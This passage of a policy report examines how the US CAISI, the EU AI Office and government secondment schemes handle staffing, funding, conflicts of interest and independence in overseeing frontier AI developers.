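| Appropriation plus half the loan | 15 |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | 20 |
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| Institute for Progress, equipped centre | 84 |
| UK AISI | about 88 |

The president's request would roughly pay for the limited centre, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The Institute also suggests a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which industry and philanthropies could support bodies such as CAISI, for instance by funding fellowships. Congress would still pay for the core work. But a developer that funded CAISI fellowships would be paying some of the people who test its models, so the fellowships would need strict terms or a different funder.

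### Collin Burns's four days as director

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, summarising the Post's reporting, wrote that the White House acted after it realised where he had worked.

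*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes the Commerce Department's account. Burns was still in onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts differ on who made the decision, but otherwise they conflict less than they seem to. Someone in his first week can be both in the job and in onboarding, and "a different direction" is not a reason, so it does not contradict the reason the Post reported.

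It was reasonable to worry about Burns. CAISI's director can learn about unreleased models made by Anthropic's competitors and has to judge Anthropic's own models. If he still owned Anthropic shares, he would have had a financial conflict, which federal ethics law can address through remedies such as divestment and recusal. But recusal would have kept him from working on Mythos, the model that most worried the government that month, and a director who could not work on it would not have been much use. An administration could reasonably have concluded that the conflict was too large to manage, although one would expect it to decide that before he started work.

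However, the reported objection looks more like part of a political dispute. On 27 February President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of it, as PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. A general worry about industry ties would also have applied to OpenAI. Burns had worked there too, but no objection to that was reported, and Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still at CAISI in July.

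Relations with Anthropic were not uniformly hostile, which slightly complicates the political reading. Days before Burns's removal, the White House chief of staff was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026). The National Security Agency was reportedly already using the model. Evidently, some officials were willing to deal with the company even as others thought that having worked there disqualified a person.

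Records from that week could settle the question. If they show that ethics officials asked Burns about his shares, proposed terms and found them inadequate, they would support the conflict-of-interest explanation. If nobody asked, it would be hard to believe that his finances were the concern. If the administration later rejected a researcher with Anthropic shares but accepted one with xAI or Google shares, it would be choosing between companies, even if it cited conflicts of interest. The evidence so far favours the political explanation, but it comes largely from anonymous sources.

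The replacement, Chris Fall, had fewer ties to AI companies and less experience of their work. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held research posts in the Navy and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He knew how to run government science, but none of these jobs involved training a frontier model. The episode may also put off other recruits, because a researcher considering a large pay cut to join CAISI now has to wonder whether the government will fall out with her old employer.

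### Fall's resignation and the halt to publication

Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a reason, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's statement in April had called him "the next Director", with no hint that he would stay only briefly. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that there still wasn't one.

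By the time Fall left, CAISI had also lost much of its freedom to publish. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the 2 June executive order into effect. They included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI could still test models internally. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

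The order moved some of the most sensitive work elsewhere. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in CAISI's publishing in a letter his office released (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

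Security is a weak reason to withhold a summary of how capable a model is, which AISI publishes and which developers often publish themselves.

CAISI still published some assessments, although several reports said it had stopped. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released a summary on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both assessments compare a Chinese model with American ones. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The American figure is more alarming, but the assessment doesn't name the models.

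Even CAISI's reporting on China has apparently shrunk. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in August. Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study these under the AI Action Plan and publish evaluations where appropriate. He also asked for the specific justification for Burns's removal, Fall's departure, the deleted web page and the block on assessments.

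Recusal and divestment could not have prevented any of this, because they deal only with private interests. A superior can still tell a CAISI tester who has no shares, no friends in the industry and no plans to work there to keep quiet about a danger she has found. Better expertise doesn't protect her either, because the superior can withhold the finding without disputing it.

The halt does not clearly meet Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture either, because nobody has shown that industry influence caused it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report. The reported causes are security concerns and a dispute within the administration over who should review models, though the public loses the same information whatever the cause.

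### Moving closer to the White House

In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same report said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement may be a looser form of the October plan.

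Critics worry that the White House could politicise judgements about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. The critics have not identified any finding that was altered, but the June halt gives their concern some support because it reportedly came from one of the two officials the three would report to.

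The other side argues that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because CAISI's tests played little part in the summer's decisions. Transformer lists Leung's role as adviser to the British prime minister among the reasons AISI seems to have more influence across government than CAISI does.

However, AISI kept publishing while it had that access, and Leung's two jobs were public knowledge. CAISI's staff were asked to report informally, so outsiders cannot easily find out who changed or delayed a finding. The arrangement would look better if CAISI resumed reports that name American models, or if the White House asked Congress for enough money for an equipped centre. Neither had happened when the Associated Press published its story.

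### Bills to put CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's present duties, so an administration can change them on its own, just as it renamed the office. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise up to $20 million a year, which Congress would have to appropriate separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

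Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require. Transformer's sources instead attributed the lower figure to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

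The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, take CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire such an auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

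A statute would make it harder to abolish CAISI or quietly drop its duties, and that stability might help it recruit. But a statute alone would not have kept Burns in his job or kept the reports public. Congress would also have to limit the grounds for dismissing the director and require CAISI to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details. Giving CAISI power over developers would take a separate provision.

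As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a permanent director, a larger budget or a statute for CAISI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Trahan reworking a separate AI bill that would expand incident reporting. Any CAISI bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. The administration, meanwhile, was pursuing a voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

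## The EU AI Office: legal powers, temporary staff and an outside scientific panel

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office can demand information from a frontier developer, which risks a fine if it refuses. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its duties include supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them only in August 2026.

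The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can add other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of these models, report serious incidents and take cybersecurity measures.

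### What the Commission can demand and order

A case would normally start with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a company for the documentation it already has to keep, and for anything else needed to check whether it complies. The Commission has to specify the information it wants, the purpose and the deadline, and state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. Someone at the Office has to know what to ask for, because a company may answer a vague request with only a polished summary.

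Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets outside software send the model questions, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording may cover a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which AISI and CAISI have obtained by agreement. But the article does not mention such a version, and a company could dispute that reading.

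The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and it must adopt detailed rules on how it selects and involves them. If the AI Office is short of testers, it could therefore have outside experts do much of the testing. Its own staff would still have to choose the experts, decide what they should look for and notice anything they missed.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that a company meet its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. This is attractive for a small regulator because it avoids a long dispute, but the company then proposes the remedy, and the Office needs enough expertise to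 tell whether it would work.

These measures are called requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also fine companies for breaking the rules, withholding or misstating information, or refusing access to a model. It has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give the company a chance to respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the Office's technical evidence has to withstand challenges from the developer's own experts.

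None of these articles requires a developer to get the Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office can order a recall, which AISI cannot, but a dangerous model could be in use for months while officials request documents, consult the Board and run tests.

### How many people enforce the rules

The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. A year later it had about 100 and hoped to reach 140 by the end of 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity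 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The member had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models after the news about Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission could not yet compel access, so a European body's access depended on the company's consent, as in Britain. Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission's staff.

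The AI Office's total of 140 staff overstates how many people supervise developers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, of which "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" do most of the enforcement. The others cover areas such as robotics, healthcare and innovation policy. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 staff between them. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

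The Office also has to promote AI in Europe while regulating it. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, question whether one organisation should combine innovation, safety and regulation, since these aims often conflict. The conflict is similar to CAISI's but less direct. Most frontier developers are American, so an Office promoting European AI companies has less reason to protect OpenAI than an American office would. The conflict would be greater if there were a strong European developer.

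### One-year contracts

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 more enforcement posts over 2027. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. The Commission is seeking technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will be able to test a model. The operations specialists may handle procurement and contract management, which suggests that the Office expects to buy some of what it needs from outside. The plan depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

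The technical profiles are close to what a regulator would want. They include people who can attack a model's safeguards, study its internal workings or assess whether someone could steal it. But applicants must pass the EU's standardised tests, have a working knowledge of a second EU language and hold EU citizenship. The citizenship rule excludes American and British researchers who would qualify for AISI.

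Job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's usual maximum is about $190,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with AISI but not the much larger gap with frontier developers. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

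Hiring also takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Political pressure to balance nationalities may slow hiring further, although Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires such a balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said a more basic problem is that there are few European specialists, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. The Office did recruit a few people with relevant experience, including one from Google and one from AISI.

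As at AISI, fixed terms may make later jobs in industry more tempting. A safety specialist who joins on a one-year contract has to think about her next employer almost at once. Even if the Commission extends her contract every time, she has to leave after six years unless she finds another kind of post. She might therefore avoid antagonizing developers even before one offers her a job. A permanent official can also leave for industry, but she doesn't have to look for a new job.

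There is little evidence of where the Office's staff go when they leave. Transformer reported that at least two moved to AISI, another public body rather than a developer, in 2025. Six years is three times as long as the 24-month appointments of AISI's better-paid staff, so the Office has more time to benefit from what a recruit learns.

The recruitment call says only that the posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The main ones are in the EU's Staff Regulations, whose duties largely apply to contract staff too. Officials may not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that impairs their independence, or hold such an interest in a company their institution oversees. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about a new job. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with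 the institution's interests.

These rules formally cover both shares and later employment. But to enforce the limits on later employment, the Commission would have to forbid former staff from working in their own field after letting their contracts run out. It may be reluctant to do that, and strict enforcement could discourage future applicants.

### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The Office opened without a lead scientific adviser or a head of its AI safety unit, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported. The safety post stayed vacant for about 18 months. The unit's new head had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

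Finding the lead scientific adviser took longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel thought this was a mistake, because the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a leading AI scientist, and a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit others. The Commission found no one suitable in the EU institutions and then invited outside candidates, a change reported in MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. It advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still empty in December 2025.

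The Commission preferred a European. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, but she withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from French President Macron. Her case suggests that a senior appointee's nationality can matter as much in Brussels as a former employer did in Washington.

The post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford, apparently around the time enforcement began in August 2026. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of systems whose behaviour is partly random. This is relevant because the Office has to judge what counts as evidence of safety. Delescluse comes from policy and Abate from a university, so they have fewer obvious ties to developers than AISI's senior researchers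 did in mid-2026. They probably also have less first-hand knowledge of how those companies train models.

### The scientific panel and its independence rules

The Commission fills part of the gap with a panel of 60 outside scientists. It took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, two months before full enforcement powers began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them, and its members may carry out evaluations. A separate Advisory Forum includes industry representatives, so companies can give advice without sitting on the panel.

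Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record in at least one relevant area. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists areas including model evaluation, cyberattacks, protection of models against theft, and ways people could lose control of AI. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group may have more than three.

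The rules still allow more foreign experts than the Office's contracts do. The European Commission's membership list shows that 11 of the 60 members come from other countries, including Canada, the United States, Britain and China. One is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher. Most members work at universities, and the rest mainly in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge.

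Members of the scientific panel may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The rule on other contracts is less clear. The call for applicants rules out any contractual relationship with such a company, both when members apply and during their two-year term. The binding text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), instead bars relationships "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". A university researcher with a small consulting contract would be ineligible under the call but might argue that the regulation allows her contract.

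Past work for an AI company does not disqualify an applicant. A researcher who left OpenAI the month before she applied could join if she declared the job. The declaration form covers employment, consultancy, seats on decision-making or advisory bodies, and research support over the previous five years. This includes support for the applicant's research group, which matters because companies fund much academic AI work. Applicants must also declare current investments above a threshold and relevant interests of their close family.

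The Commission publishes these declarations with the members' CVs, so outsiders can check a panel member's interests, which they cannot do for an AISI researcher. But members report their own interests, and the form sets no threshold at which shares or a research grant disqualify them. The panel's secretariat, which the Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide jointly, has to decide how to handle each conflict.

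The panel's independence from the Office is less clear. Abate joined the panel in June, according to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and was still on the Commission's list when it was updated on 5 November, though the list may be out of date. If he is both a panel member and the Office's lead scientist, he could vote to send the Office a warning and then advise it on how to respond. Article 68 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone in their panel work, but that rule would be harder to trust if he held both posts.

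The Commission accepts closer ties to business when it wants to promote AI than when it wants to police it. It appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* says it did not have the same breadth of expertise immediately available, which is the usual reason for bringing in people from industry. Snabe advises on the use of AI in industry and has no stated role in enforcing the Act, so his appointment does not get around the panel's rules.

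### How an alert about a model would work

The panel's strongest power is to send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Article 90 allows this if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

If a panel member finds that a newly released model can break into hospital networks, a danger its developer rated as low, she can start preparing an alert without asking the Office. The alert must give a contact at the company and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. At least 31 of the 60 members must support it. Requiring a majority protects the company from one researcher's mistake or grudge, but it also means she has to persuade a large group, many of whom specialise in something else.

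She might want to see the developer's own test records first. The panel cannot demand them from the company. Instead, a rapporteur, the member put in charge of a task, has to ask the Office to request them, with the consent of at least a third of the panel. Once the Office considers the request complete, it has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the documents. A member who starts an alert on her own initiative may not have been made a rapporteur, and it is unclear how she could then use this route.

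A member of the scientific panel who alerts the Office to a danger may be working unpaid. The regulation provides payment for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the Office has requested. An alert the Office did not request, perhaps because it had overlooked the danger, does not seem to qualify. This is a strange incentive, because such alerts add the most to what the Office already knows.

Once it has a complete alert, the Office again has two weeks to decide whether to close the matter or to inform the AI Board and use its powers. In the hospital example, it might demand the developer's records and then appoint outside specialists to repeat the attack. If their results raised serious concern, the Commission could restrict the model or order the company to reduce the risk. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel would advise on these measures.

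The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to suspected risks and offer expertise, but the Office keeps the legal power and makes the final decision. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give them when it refuses a request for information. Panel members who disagree with the closure of an alert cannot reveal confidential material to argue against it. Requiring the Office to publish a short explanation, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would let outsiders see whether it was ignoring its experts.

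The Commission's page on the panel mentions no alert so far, but it lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about model monitoring, self-improving AI systems, and incidents in which people lost control of models. The Commission can evidently convene the panel on urgent subjects. But part-time experts with other jobs cannot follow dozens of companies from week to week, and an alert is useful only if someone at the Office can follow up on it.

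### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Office also relied on outsiders to spell out what the law requires. The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 participants commented in plenary sessions and workshops. The drafters missed a deadline of 2 May 2025, and an official blamed the delay on requests for longer consultation. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the finished Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

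The Code is voluntary, but it has legal weight because the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The Office will also use it as a guide to good practice. The experts wrote it while the Office had no lead scientific adviser and no head of AI safety, the two officials who would have been best placed to question the text on its behalf.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that developers had better access to the drafting of the Code than other participants did, and that contractors involved had commercial ties to the industry. These are separate problems. A contractor with such ties has a conflict of interest even if it runs every meeting fairly. Better access for developers is partly defensible, because they know which tests are feasible and will have to follow the Code. It becomes information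 capture if developers claim that a safeguard is impractical and nobody present can contradict them.

Neither complaint would show that the Code is worse for the public. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a critic would have to trace a dropped or weakened requirement to pressure from developers. Comparing successive drafts with the companies' submissions could provide that evidence. US technology companies called earlier drafts restrictive, but that does not rule out capture, because a company may say the same about a text it has already managed to soften.

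### The first months of enforcement

Virkkunen had said that answering requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026, and the Office apparently sent a first round that month. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026), the most detailed account, describes formal requests on 29 August to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under two headings: safety and security, and copyright and transparency. The Office had also opened a tool for complaints and whistleblowers, and had issued no fines by early September.

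There are reasons to be cautious about this account. The website calls the writer a "Forkast mind", which seems to mean an AI program. 29 August was a Saturday, an odd day for the Commission to send formal letters. The article also gives an outdated figure for the size of the Office's staff. Its description of the requests fits the powers in Article 91, but its prediction of a "crackdown" by the end of the year is speculation based on the recruitment call. The 40 posts in that call are for 2027, so those recruits could not have handled the first replies.

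If more than 30 companies answered under both headings, the Office received at least 60 sets of documents. Its safety unit has a little over 40 people, who also have other work. They could check whether each company had answered every question, but judging whether a developer had tested its model hard enough would take much longer. The fine for misleading information deters a company only if it thinks somebody might notice that the information is misleading.

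By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a published finding based on the replies. The Office has yet to show that it can do the work, but three months is a short time for a case that may end up in court, so the lack of visible action is not evidence that it cannot. A decision that a particular safety test was inadequate, with reasons that other experts could examine, would be good evidence of its ability, as would an evaluation that contradicted a developer's account of its own model. A fine for a late reply would not demonstrate technical expertise.

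## Company employees on loan to government, and what studies of job moves find

Staff on the EU AI Office's one-year contracts have to think early about who will employ them next. Employees on secondment usually know they will return to the company that lent them. They bring a public body up-to-date knowledge of the industry, but they keep a tie to their company that someone who has resigned does not have.

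### How a secondment works

Either the company or the public body can pay a secondee's salary. If the company pays, the public body gets an expert it might not be able to afford, but her income depends on the company while she works for the public. If the public body pays, her salary no longer depends on the company, though she may still own shares in it or be due to receive more.

The host agency normally supervises a loaned employee's daily work and decides what she may see. At a testing institute, she could see a competitor's unreleased model or the methods testers use to get past safeguards. A duty of confidentiality can stop her from taking documents back to her company, but not from remembering which of the competitor's ideas worked.

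The company controls what happens to a loaned employee when she returns. Even if it firmly promises her old job back, it may not promote her later, and the job may not survive a reorganisation. She therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with her managers, even if they never mention her government work.

Someone who has resigned from a company may also own its shares, have friends there and hope to return. But the company can no longer promote or dismiss her, and she has usually given up any unvested shares. Resigning therefore makes her more independent but also makes her harder to recruit. A secondee gives up much less, so a government can attract people who would never resign, but it loses them after a year or two.

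Von Knebel thinks well-designed secondments can build expertise inside a regulator, and that short ones carry the most risk. Singapore brings company staff into government and also sends civil servants to work in companies, so that some of the people who know the industry are career officials.

### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force shows in unusual detail how a government can borrow company employees. It is not an AI safety regulator, but an AI regulator could borrow staff on the same terms. Tech Force recruits modernise government computer systems and help agencies use AI. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the programme's listed projects do not include evaluating frontier models, which CAISI does.

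The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, started Tech Force in December 2025. OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. Nine more joined on 8 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The companies offer training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and, in OPM's words, help create "paths for Tech Force alumni into the private sector".

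Most Tech Force recruits are early-career engineers on two-year terms. They aren't on loan from anyone, but they know which companies have promised to consider them for jobs afterwards. A smaller group of experienced engineering managers take unpaid leave from a partner company, with the idea that they can return to their old jobs. OPM finds and assesses candidates, while the agencies hire, pay and supervise them. Salaries run from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Fortune (2025) and other outlets that the managers become full-time federal employees under the ordinary ethics rules but do not have to sell their shares.

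Recruitment for Tech Force has been slow. About 500 engineers were at work in mid-November 2026, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials said the obstacles included veterans' hiring preferences and long onboarding.

There were even fewer managers on loan from companies. OPM had spoken of more than 100, but in May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, counted about 15 in the pipeline, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The first was about to start at OPM itself. In June OPM still had not named that manager's company, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell which decisions the manager should stay out of.

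The government also created part of the shortage it is now trying to fill. It has lost more than 16,500 IT staff since President Trump took office, through layoffs and paid departure schemes. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why it was replacing its own workforce with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". Her objection is strongest for ordinary software work, which the former staff could have done, and would be weaker for frontier AI testing, because few of them had trained or tested a frontier model.

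### Why borrowed managers may keep their shares

Technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in instalments as long as she stays. Employees who resign typically forfeit their unvested shares. This was a serious obstacle for the Tech Force, because section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids outside pay for government work. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called the problem "existential", since almost anyone OPM wanted from the private sector would have unvested shares.

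*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a March opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that shares awarded earlier may generally keep vesting while a manager is in government. The Office's opinions bind the executive branch. A payment violates Section 209 only if there is an "intentional, direct link" between it and the government work. The Office found no such link where the company had awarded the shares under its normal pay policy before the secondment came up, and where they would also vest during other kinds of leave.

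The opinion's example is an employee who received a share grant in December 2024 that vests quarterly over three years, and who then spends 12 months in government. Four of her 12 instalments would vest in that time. If the whole grant were worth $600,000 and the share price held steady, she would receive $200,000 in company shares that year, at least as much as her government salary. Legally, this is payment for her earlier work, but her income that year still depends heavily on the company's share price and on her remaining an employee.

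The Office of Legal Counsel attached conditions. Companies should make any discretionary share awards before they decide whom to nominate, so that an award cannot reward someone for going. Employees on leave for government work should not get better benefits than those on leave for comparable reasons. The Office also suggests, but does not require, that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency not lend it staff.

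Some of the opinion's assumptions fit an AI regulator poorly. OPM asked the Office to assume that the employee comes from a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, works on "discrete technology projects" and makes no policy. The Office did not consider shares in start-ups. It understood that a typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced, but an OPM spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that the opinion would mainly help the managers. A senior researcher on loan from a private AI company to the office that tests the company's models would differ from the opinion's example in almost every respect.

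Above all, the opinion assumes that the employee will stay out of any matter affecting her company. Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that an official who owns AI shares and advises the government on AI would have been "a no-go" in his time. Recusal is easy enough for an engineer who repairs a housing department's database, but much harder for one at an agency that oversees a handful of companies, including her employer.

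Kupor expects OPM to set up more exchange programmes, and pointed readers to a footnote in the opinion that extends its reasoning beyond technology companies. According to Mint, he also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. OPM could therefore plausibly set up a similar scheme for AI oversight, although it has not announced one.

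### Exchange schemes in the US and Canada

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years and sometimes for four. Private companies can't lend staff under it. An AI regulator could use the Act to borrow a computer scientist who has never worked for a developer, though she might have a company research grant or rely on a company's computers.

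Canada's scheme is open to companies. According to von Knebel, the government recently renamed it from Interchange Canada to the Build Canada Exchange and wants leaders from technology, finance and science.

| Arrangement | Who can lend staff | Who pays the salary | Tie to the old employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force manager | Partner companies | The agency | On unpaid leave; shares may keep vesting |
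| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Universities, other governments, some nonprofits | Either side, often sharing the cost | Returns to the old post |
| Canadian exchange | Companies and other outside bodies | Usually the home employer, which the government repays | Remains an employee |
| Permanent hire | Nobody | The agency | No right of return; unvested shares usually lost |

In June 2026 Hennecken said he also wanted to send more federal employees to companies (FedScoop, *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*). The Defense Department already has such a scheme. An official who spends a year at a developer would learn how it trains its models and bring that knowledge back to a government career. She might also return with a job offer or a new respect for the company's engineers, so she would need much the same safeguards as a company employee on loan.

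### What US conflict-of-interest law requires

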